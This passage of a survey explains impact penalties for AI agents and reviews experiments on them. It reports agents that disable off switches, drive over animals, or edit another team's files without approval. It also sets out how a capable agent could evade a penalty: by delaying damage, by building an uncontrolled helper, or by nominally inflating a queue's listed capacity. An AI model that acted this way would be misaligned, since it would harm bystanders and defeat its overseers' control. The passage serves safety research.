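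With γ = 0.99, opening a door that the agent could close again in five steps gives a penalty of 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05. With γ = 1, the penalty is zero for anything the agent can certainly reverse. In both cases, breaking one vase gives the maximum penalty of 1, and so does breaking a hundred. Once an agent has broken eggs to make an omelette, setting the kitchen on fire would therefore not increase its penalty.

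Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

For example, suppose an agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it along a wall. Neither push lets the agent return to the exact starting state, so unreachability penalises both equally and the agent takes the shorter route. Relative reachability penalises the corner more, because it makes every state with the box somewhere else unreachable.

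Attainable utility replaces states with goals. Designers choose a set of auxiliary rewards, and the penalty is the average change in the best score the agent could still achieve on each. To see how the three measures differ, suppose a room contains three vases, and the only thing that varies is which of them are broken. There are then eight possible states. The last column uses one auxiliary goal per vase, worth 1 if the vase is whole, and all three columns ignore discounting:

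| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |

Breaking one vase rules out the four states in which it is whole, half of the total. Breaking a second rules out half of those that remain. The relative reachability penalty therefore grows with each vase broken, but each adds half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and the other 99 together add less than 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on people's feedback. With attainable utility, designers can get the same effect by choosing suitable goals.

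Krakovna and colleagues compared the combinations in small grid environments based on the sushi, the vase on the belt and the box. These unwanted incentives appeared:

| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Ignores the size of a loss | Interference | Interference |
| Inaction | Ignores the size of a loss; offsetting if discounted | Offsetting, with one exception | Offsetting in most cases |
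| Stepwise inaction | Ignores the size of a loss | None of the three | None of the three |

Relative reachability and attainable utility thus avoid all three problems when combined with the stepwise inaction baseline. The exception in the middle row is relative reachability without discounting, which also avoids all three if it counts only losses. An agent that has rescued a vase could still break it, so no state has become unreachable and the rescue incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline avoids interference only because the agent cannot get back to the starting state whether or not it takes the sushi, so the penalty is always 1 and does not affect its choice.

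Krakovna and colleagues regard avoiding these three incentives as a bare minimum. A penalty on the size of an agent's effects also counts harmless and good changes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Raising λ doesn't help, because the agent either keeps using the toxic reaction or shuts the plant down. The penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

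### Attainable Utility Preservation

Turner and colleagues developed the attainable-utility measure into a method called Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP). They assume that designers will make mistakes in the reward and correct them later. A correction helps little if the agent has already broken equipment it needs to pursue the corrected reward. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue that reward, even though nobody knows yet what it will be.

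One way to limit an agent's effect on the world is to preserve its ability to pursue other goals. Very different goals often depend on the same things, such as working equipment and a clear floor, so an agent that can still achieve many of them can probably achieve the right one too. In small test environments, even randomly generated reward functions were useful as the other goals.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The agent maximises

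R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · ( Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ) / ( Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) )

The numerator is the total change in what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing. The denominator is the total it could achieve after doing nothing, which must be positive. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both totals, so the ratio stays the same.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, sweeping the floor and arranging flowers in a vase. Doing nothing leaves attainable values of 10 and 4. Breaking the vase leaves 10 and 0. The scaled penalty is

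( |10 − 10| + |0 − 4| ) / (10 + 4) = 4/14 ≈ 0.29

If breaking the vase earns a reward of 1, the robot gets 1 − 4λ/14 in total, which is better than doing nothing as long as λ is below 3.5. If the robot could instead go round the vase for a reward of 0.9, without changing either value, it would break the vase only if 1 − 4λ/14 exceeded 0.9, so any λ above 0.35 would protect the vase. The penalty can be much weaker when a harmless alternative earns nearly the same reward.

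The penalty also limits how high λ can go. If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent can achieve nothing further on any auxiliary goal, so all the values fall to zero and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. A reward of 1 for finishing is then worth getting only if λ is below 1. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how wrong the designers think the reward might be.

AUP needs less computation than relative reachability. In a world with 1,000 states, relative reachability requires a million values, one for each pair of states. AUP requires one set of values for each auxiliary goal, and the agent can learn these by ordinary reinforcement learning. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to use the factory's equipment. These skills would serve as the auxiliary goals when the agent takes on a more ambitious task. The agent would lose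 reward for anything that affected its ability to do those jobs, and nobody would have to list the possible accidents.

### Why gains in ability count as well

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP penalises gains too. An agent that has become much more able to pursue any goal may be harder for its designers to correct, which is a reason to penalise gains even though the designers would be glad if the agent became better at what they really want.

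Suppose the robot could take over the whole workshop, raising its attainable values from 10 and 4 to 30 and 12. A penalty on losses alone would be zero. Under AUP, the scaled penalty is (20 + 8)/14 = 2, which is seven times the penalty for breaking the vase. Losses can give a scaled penalty of at most 1, because the values cannot fall below zero, but a large gain can give a much higher one.

Shutdown is the most important case. If the designers are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing will soon leave it unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch therefore increases its attainable values compared with doing nothing. AUP penalises this increase, but a penalty on losses alone does not. AUP also discourages the robot from switching itself off when nobody else is going to, because that would be a large loss. Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with an inaction baseline, agents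 disabled an off switch if the penalty counted only losses but not if it counted all changes.

The comparison has to extend far enough into the future. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step, and the robot has two steps in which to disable the switch. With γ = 0.996, disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is still worth about 249, because the robot could disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is based on a difference of 1 point. With an inaction rollout, the robot remains idle until the switch is used, so the difference is close to 250.

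Gains in attainable utility are closely related to power-seeking. Money, computing power and control over other people's equipment help with most goals, so acquiring them raises most of the auxiliary values. If there are many varied auxiliary goals, the penalty roughly tracks changes in POWER, the measure of average attainable reward described earlier. Turner's thesis therefore presents AUP as part of an attempt to build capable agents that do not seek power, even if nobody has fully solved how to give them the right goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, adds that counting both increases and decreases helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

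The disadvantage is that useful work often increases an agent's abilities. Repairing a machine or building a better tool helps with many goals, so AUP penalises it as much as an equally large gain from theft. The formula also measures only the agent's own ability to pursue the chosen goals, so the agent can avoid the penalty in ways the next section discusses.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

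Relative reachability and AUP started as intuitive ideas about what a side effect is. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) instead derived a similar method from the simple assumption that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Under this assumption, breaking a vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it afterwards.

The agent therefore gets extra reward according to how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen future task. Each task is to reach a goal state and is worth γᴺ if it takes N steps. Returning to the starting state is one of these tasks, so the method also rewards reversibility. Designers give the extra reward as much weight as they can without stopping the agent from doing its present task.

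By itself, this reward encourages interference. An agent that might later have to serve sushi should stop the customer from eating it now. To prevent this, the method simulates a second agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the reward depends on whichever takes longer:

value of task i = E[ γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) ]

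where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from the real agent's state and Nᵢ(s′) is the number from the baseline state. With γ = 0.9, some possible cases are:

| Future task | Steps from the baseline state | Steps from the agent's state | Value without a baseline | Value with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vase, left whole | 5 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Use the vase, broken by the agent | 5 | Never | 0 | 0 |
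| Serve the sushi, eaten by the customer | Never | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Serve the sushi, taken by the agent | Never | 2 | 0.81 | 0 |

The agent still has a reason to leave the vase whole, but no longer has one to take the sushi.

The paper also defines interference. If the present task gives no reward, so that the agent pursues only the extra reward, the agent has an interference incentive when some policy earns more than the baseline policy does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no such incentive in a deterministic world, where nothing happens by chance. The larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′) is never less than Nᵢ(s′), so no policy can get more from any task than the baseline policy does.

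In a deterministic world, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. It therefore allows offsetting, and if all goal states are equally likely, the agent is again penalised less for breaking a second vase than for breaking the first.

Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a visitor to a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Designers want the agent to let this happen in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. The agent has to know what would have happened without it on this occasion, not just how often the vase breaks on average. A simulator can replay the same chance events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

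### Making the whole world look unchanged

AUP, relative reachability and the future-tasks method all depend on what the agent itself could do next. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare the whole world with one in which the AI was never switched on. The AI's start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares its predictions for a world where the signal arrived with those for a world where the gas blocked it.

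Penalising an AI's effect on the world is difficult because everything it does changes the world in some way, and the physical size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that expects its actions to unbalance the Earth slightly and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass affected, killing every human would be a trivial change compared with that shift.

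Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete list of values for these facts, the impact is

R = max over V of | P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off) |

The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of these facts. The list has to leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its electricity use. An AI that already controlled the world could set every fact to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that much control.

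Comparing probabilities helps with chaotic effects, which the agent cannot predict. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for an undecided voter, who then swings a very close election. The outcome changes, but the AI could not have predicted it, so its probabilities for the two candidates are about the same whether it is on or off. A comparison with one alternative history would count the whole election as the AI's impact. Lindner and colleagues warn that such comparisons could make nearly every action look harmful to an agent that predicts details well, so it would either do nothing or need a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. They recommend comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no working method that did so.

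Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring an AI's impact by how useful it is to know that the AI was switched on. If this fact makes little difference to the expected value of the future under a wide range of goals, the AI has had little impact. Another version measures how easily someone in the future could detect that the AI had existed. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had little effect on the world. The less evidence an ideal investigator would need to tell that the AI had been on, the greater its impact.

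An AI with no detectable effects would be useless, so the proposals include ways to allow some effects. The simplest is to exclude the AI's message from the penalty. The AI then has no reason to affect the world in any other way, but the message itself could still be dangerous.

A more cautious approach is to compare the AI's advice with a random choice. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if the AI is switched off. A year later, the designers announce whether the chosen stock did best. The AI has to keep the world similar to one where a random choice happened to be the best stock, which would occur one time in a thousand. It can therefore give excellent advice, but only advice that people might have received by luck.

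Two AIs could also produce a large effect together. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each considers only worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. The laser hits because both AIs are on. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is running. Several low-impact AIs could also do great harm together by accident in the same way.

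Designers still have to choose the weight of the penalty, μ in Armstrong and Levinstein's notation and λ elsewhere. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it may not be safe to take the natural approach of starting with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. The designers might lower μ a million times without any effect, and the next reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may even be no value of μ at which the AI acts safely, because news that it had done anything at all could influence politics, the economy and later AI research. They also recommend capping the reward for the task, because a large enough reward could otherwise outweigh any penalty.

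## Do impact penalties prevent side effects?

Researchers first tested impact penalties between 2018 and 2020, in small grid worlds and then in one much larger game. The penalties usually reduced the measured side effects. The loss in task reward depended on the environment and on λ, the weight of the penalty.

### The first grid-world tests

The comparison of penalties by Krakovna and colleagues, described in the previous section, also included an agent with no penalty. On a scale from 0 (the behaviour the designers wanted to avoid) to 1 (the behaviour they wanted), this agent scored 0.8 in the sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment. Those two environments therefore mainly test whether a penalty creates a new problem, such as the agent taking a customer's lunch. Only the box environment tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect that would otherwise happen. There, the agent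 with no penalty pushed the box into the corner and scored 0, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1 whatever the baseline state.

These agents had two advantages that designers could not give them outside a test. They had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The experimenters also tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best true performance, which the agent never observed.

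In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. They used five environments, each with one kind of bad behaviour: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. The agent earned 1 point for its task, and the experimenters privately subtracted 2 if it misbehaved. They then varied the design:

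| Agent | Bad behaviour that remained |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Full AUP | None |
| AUP without rollouts | Off switch |
| AUP penalising only losses of ability | Off switch |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | Off switch, vase |

Full AUP used 30 random reward functions as its other goals, though five were enough in a separate test. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it had AUP's baseline and also penalised gains. The results therefore support AUP's baseline and its penalty on gains more than they support measuring how well the agent can achieve goals instead of which states it can reach.

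In the off-switch environment, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. The best possible outcome was to leave the task unfinished, so avoiding this side effect meant giving up the whole task reward.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tested their method of rewarding an agent for staying able to do future tasks. Besides a vase and a box, they used two puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and the coins it has to collect. Pushing a box against a wall gets the agent to the coins sooner but leaves the box stuck. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode:

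| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| For future tasks, estimated by a network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return failed wherever the task required an irreversible step. Once the agent collected a coin, it lost that reward and had nothing more to gain from being careful. The future-task reward avoided this problem, but the exact version needed too much memory for the largest puzzle. A neural network that estimated how quickly the agent could reach each goal made the method practical for that puzzle, but about a third of the side effects remained.

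The network version also worked fairly well with the sushi. The agent interfered with the dish 0.64 times per episode without a baseline policy to compare against, and 0.05 times with one.

In these experiments, the designers chose the highest penalty weight at which the exact agent still earned its full task reward, or at which the network-based agent earned at least 90% of it. Designers could follow this rule outside a test, because it requires only the task reward. The rule limits how much task reward the agent loses because of the penalty, but it does not measure how many side effects remain.

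### Attainable utility in a larger world

SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, was a harder test. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The SafeLife agent moves through this world creating and destroying cells. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

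Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) studied that problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but the reward ignored the green patterns already there. They measured side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from those that would have existed without the agent.

SafeLife has billions of possible states, so the agent could not learn dozens of random goals as it had in the small grids. Turner and colleagues instead let it wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view into a single number. The agent's one auxiliary goal was to make this number high, although nobody had chosen the number for its meaning. The agent first learned how well it could pursue that goal, and then trained on its real task with a penalty for changing this ability. Compared with an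 agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, the results were:

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A penalty raised the task reward in two of the four tasks, which is surprising because a penalty cannot increase the reward of an agent that already maximises it. But these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty happened to guide them towards useful behaviour. The penalty also affects only what the agent learns to do, so the agent can still cause serious damage during training.

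The experimenters compared AUP with a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks where cells did not appear at random, the simpler penalty generally limited side effects at least about as well as AUP, and clearly better when the task was to remove red cells, but the agent earned less task reward. Where new cells kept appearing by themselves, this starting-state baseline failed, and the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

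Some of the gains from AUP may be smaller than they appear in the table. Turner and colleagues had tuned their settings on the first task, where AUP did best. In a second set of runs on that task, with other randomly generated levels, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the ordinary agent and earned 98% as much reward. They also tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training. When they used more levels, side effects tended to increase, although every version of AUP they tried still caused fewer than the ordinary agent.

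### Choosing λ

Both sets of AUP tests show that λ can easily be too high. In the small grids, the agent never reached its goal once λ was above 1, but in the crate environment a very small λ let the side effect return. In SafeLife, the agent did well at λ = 0.1 and became more cautious at 0.5. As λ rose towards 5, it stopped moving altogether.

After the grid tests, Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent became useful. Lindner and colleagues object, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, that a single reduction might lead straight to harm. They recommend testing the agent in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, much as a bank tests a trading program on past prices and then on extreme ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a method that raises λ after each violation observed during use and lowers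 it otherwise. This keeps the long-run violation rate at or below a chosen target, as long as a safe fallback action is always available and someone observes the violations.

### Language-model agents

In two 2026 tests of language-model agents, the experimenters either wrote the penalty for a side effect into the agents' instructions or left it out. They did not calculate the penalty from what the agents could still achieve.

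*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fuel language models will use to avoid a harm that their instructions do not mention. Each of nine models directed two tractors bringing in corn. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it with no fuel penalty or go round it, which usually took 2 of about 200 units of fuel. Driving over a rock took 10 units.

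When the instructions mentioned only deliveries and teamwork, six reasoning models drove over 85% to 100% of the animals. They reliably avoided the rocks, so they understood the controls and responded to a stated penalty. The cup-fetching robot has the same problem with the vase, which its designers left out of its reward.

Adding "morality" to the list of things the crew would be scored on, without defining it, brought the rate below 6% for five of those six models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still drove over 39% of the animals. Some models were also more sensitive to fuel use than others. As the fuel needed to go round rose from 1 unit to 8, Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 17% to 39%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose by only about 4 percentage points.

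The effect of the morality instruction was fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, which didn't mention animals, raised the share of animals Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%. The instruction also made no significant difference to how much corn the models took from the neighbour's field, perhaps because the program prompted them directly to decide what to do about each animal but never presented taking the corn as a moral choice. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that their treatment of animals would count towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1%. Specifying the harm in this way worked best, but impact penalties are meant to prevent harms that nobody has anticipated.

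*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty for harm more directly. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each can edit only its own files and must ask a reviewer for any change to the other's. When the reviewer stops responding, the agent that owns the file often makes the change as a favour, without being told to help. In "trap" tasks, the obvious version of the change breaks an absent team's service, but a more careful version breaks nothing.

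The penalty was a scoring rule in the agents' instructions, and they had no training on it. They earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed, and both lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. They also saw a running record of these losses. With the penalty, the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks in which the owner did a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Over 200 trap tasks, the percentages correspond to these counts:

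| | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | No favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 68 | 87 | 45 |
| Penalty for harm | 34 | 107 | 59 |
| Report on which edit broke which test | 36 | 138 | 26 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours and increased the number of harmless ones, but in 14 more tasks the agent that needed help did not get it. In the last row, the agents had no penalty but received a report after each task that traced any damage to a particular edit. The reports prevented almost as much harm as the penalty and led to much more help. In this test, the agents seem to have lacked information about the damage at least as much as they lacked a reason to avoid it.

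Choudhury and colleagues found that the penalty often worked as intended. In one task, an agent without the penalty raised a page-size limit for every service, while an agent with it created a separate limit for the one service that needed it. But in another task, the penalty led an agent to skip a change that it had made safely without the penalty.

The penalty was tested on only one model, GPT-6 Luna. Without a penalty, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks, so the choice of model can matter more than the penalty. A working reviewer also solved most of the problem. When the reviewer was available throughout, Luna did no favours, and the agents that needed changes completed 93% of their tasks.

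A third approach labels the agent's tools. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office where each tool's label records whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a change that someone could correct later, or does something irreversible. They class sending an email as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. A program can then replay an agent's actions and check whether the agent asked the user before each irreversible one. This approach needs no baseline state or auxiliary goals, but someone has to label every tool correctly.

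Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on examples of good behaviour rather than with an impact penalty. Before training, one model deleted or sent things without asking 94 times on one set of test tasks. After training, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Its caution carried over less well than its efficiency. A model whose tool descriptions had no labels learned to ask before using particular tools, but lost much of this habit when the tools were new. Adding the labels helped only a little. An agent can therefore learn to avoid the side effects in its training examples without learning to consider what an unfamiliar action will change.

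### Could a capable agent get round a penalty?

These experiments show that penalties can reduce the side effects researchers choose to measure. They provide little evidence about agents that search for harmful actions the penalty misses, and that evidence is not reassuring. In the grid worlds, even very simple agents put the vase back on the belt or disabled the off switch when a flaw in the penalty made this worthwhile. Krakovna and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding such flaws.

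An agent can avoid a penalty by delaying the damage. AUP failed the off-switch test without rollouts because it missed the delayed effect described earlier. It passed with rollouts, but these ran only to the ninth time step, so damage that the agent could still prevent at that point would not count toward the penalty.

The rollouts proposed for relative reachability have no cut-off, but they give less weight to later steps. With γ = 0.99, damage that becomes unavoidable only after 100 steps incurs 37% of the full penalty, which falls to 0.7% after 500 steps. An agent that can plan far enough ahead could make the penalty arbitrarily small by delaying the damage.

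One response is to compare the world with one where the agent had never acted, so that the penalty counts the damage whenever it happens. This works only if the agent is still being scored when the damage happens, and it again gives the agent an incentive to undo useful work.

The penalty also depends on predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent that wrongly predicts that a vase will break anyway has no reason to protect it. In the 2020 experiments on small grids, agents learned from experience what happens when they do nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not tried doing nothing. They did about as well as agents with an exact model.

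In a complicated world, better prediction can make the problem worse, because an agent that foresees how even its own movements change the weather may be penalised for almost everything it does. Lindner and colleagues add that this matters less when only unusual actions have such effects, because a penalty that stops an agent from firing a weapon does not prevent ordinary work. Designers could describe the world in coarser terms, so that small changes are not penalised. But an advanced agent might form its own, more detailed description to improve its predictions, and the designers would then no longer control what counts as a change.

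Doing nothing can be harmful, as in the earlier driving example, and comparing with inaction from the start doesn't help if the agent took over a moving car. Experts could write a safe policy to use as the baseline, but Lindner and colleagues note that this takes time and is not always possible. They consider the problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control. They also suggest having the agent ask a person what to do when the penalty is high, which could help when both acting and not acting are risky, if there is time to ask.

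An agent could also avoid the penalty by building a helper, because AUP measures only what the agent itself could achieve. In the earlier workshop example, the robot incurred a penalty of 2λ for taking over the workshop, because this made it better able to sweep and arrange flowers. Suppose the robot instead builds a machine that takes over the workshop to fetch cups and ignores the robot's instructions. If the machine leaves the robot exactly as able to sweep and arrange flowers as before, the penalty is zero. Building a machine that obeyed the robot would raise the robot's attainable values and incur a penalty, so the formula favours a helper that nobody controls over one that the robot controls.

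In practice, a powerful helper would probably get in the robot's way or help it by accident, and AUP would penalise either. This reply is weaker if the agent is clever enough to design a helper that doesn't affect the agent's own attainable values. A stronger reply is to measure changes in the world, whoever makes them. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world where the AI was never switched on does this, because the helper would not exist in that world. The penalty for harmful favours also did this, since both agents lost points for a broken test, whichever one made the edit.

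Such a measure still misses side effects it doesn't check for. In one of the favour tasks, a service needed a larger share of a message queue. Without the penalty, the owner gave it one, which left less capacity for the other services. With the penalty, the owner also raised the queue's listed capacity from 1,200 to 1,680, so the other services nominally had as much capacity as before. This counted as harmless in the tests, although nobody had shown that the extra capacity existed.
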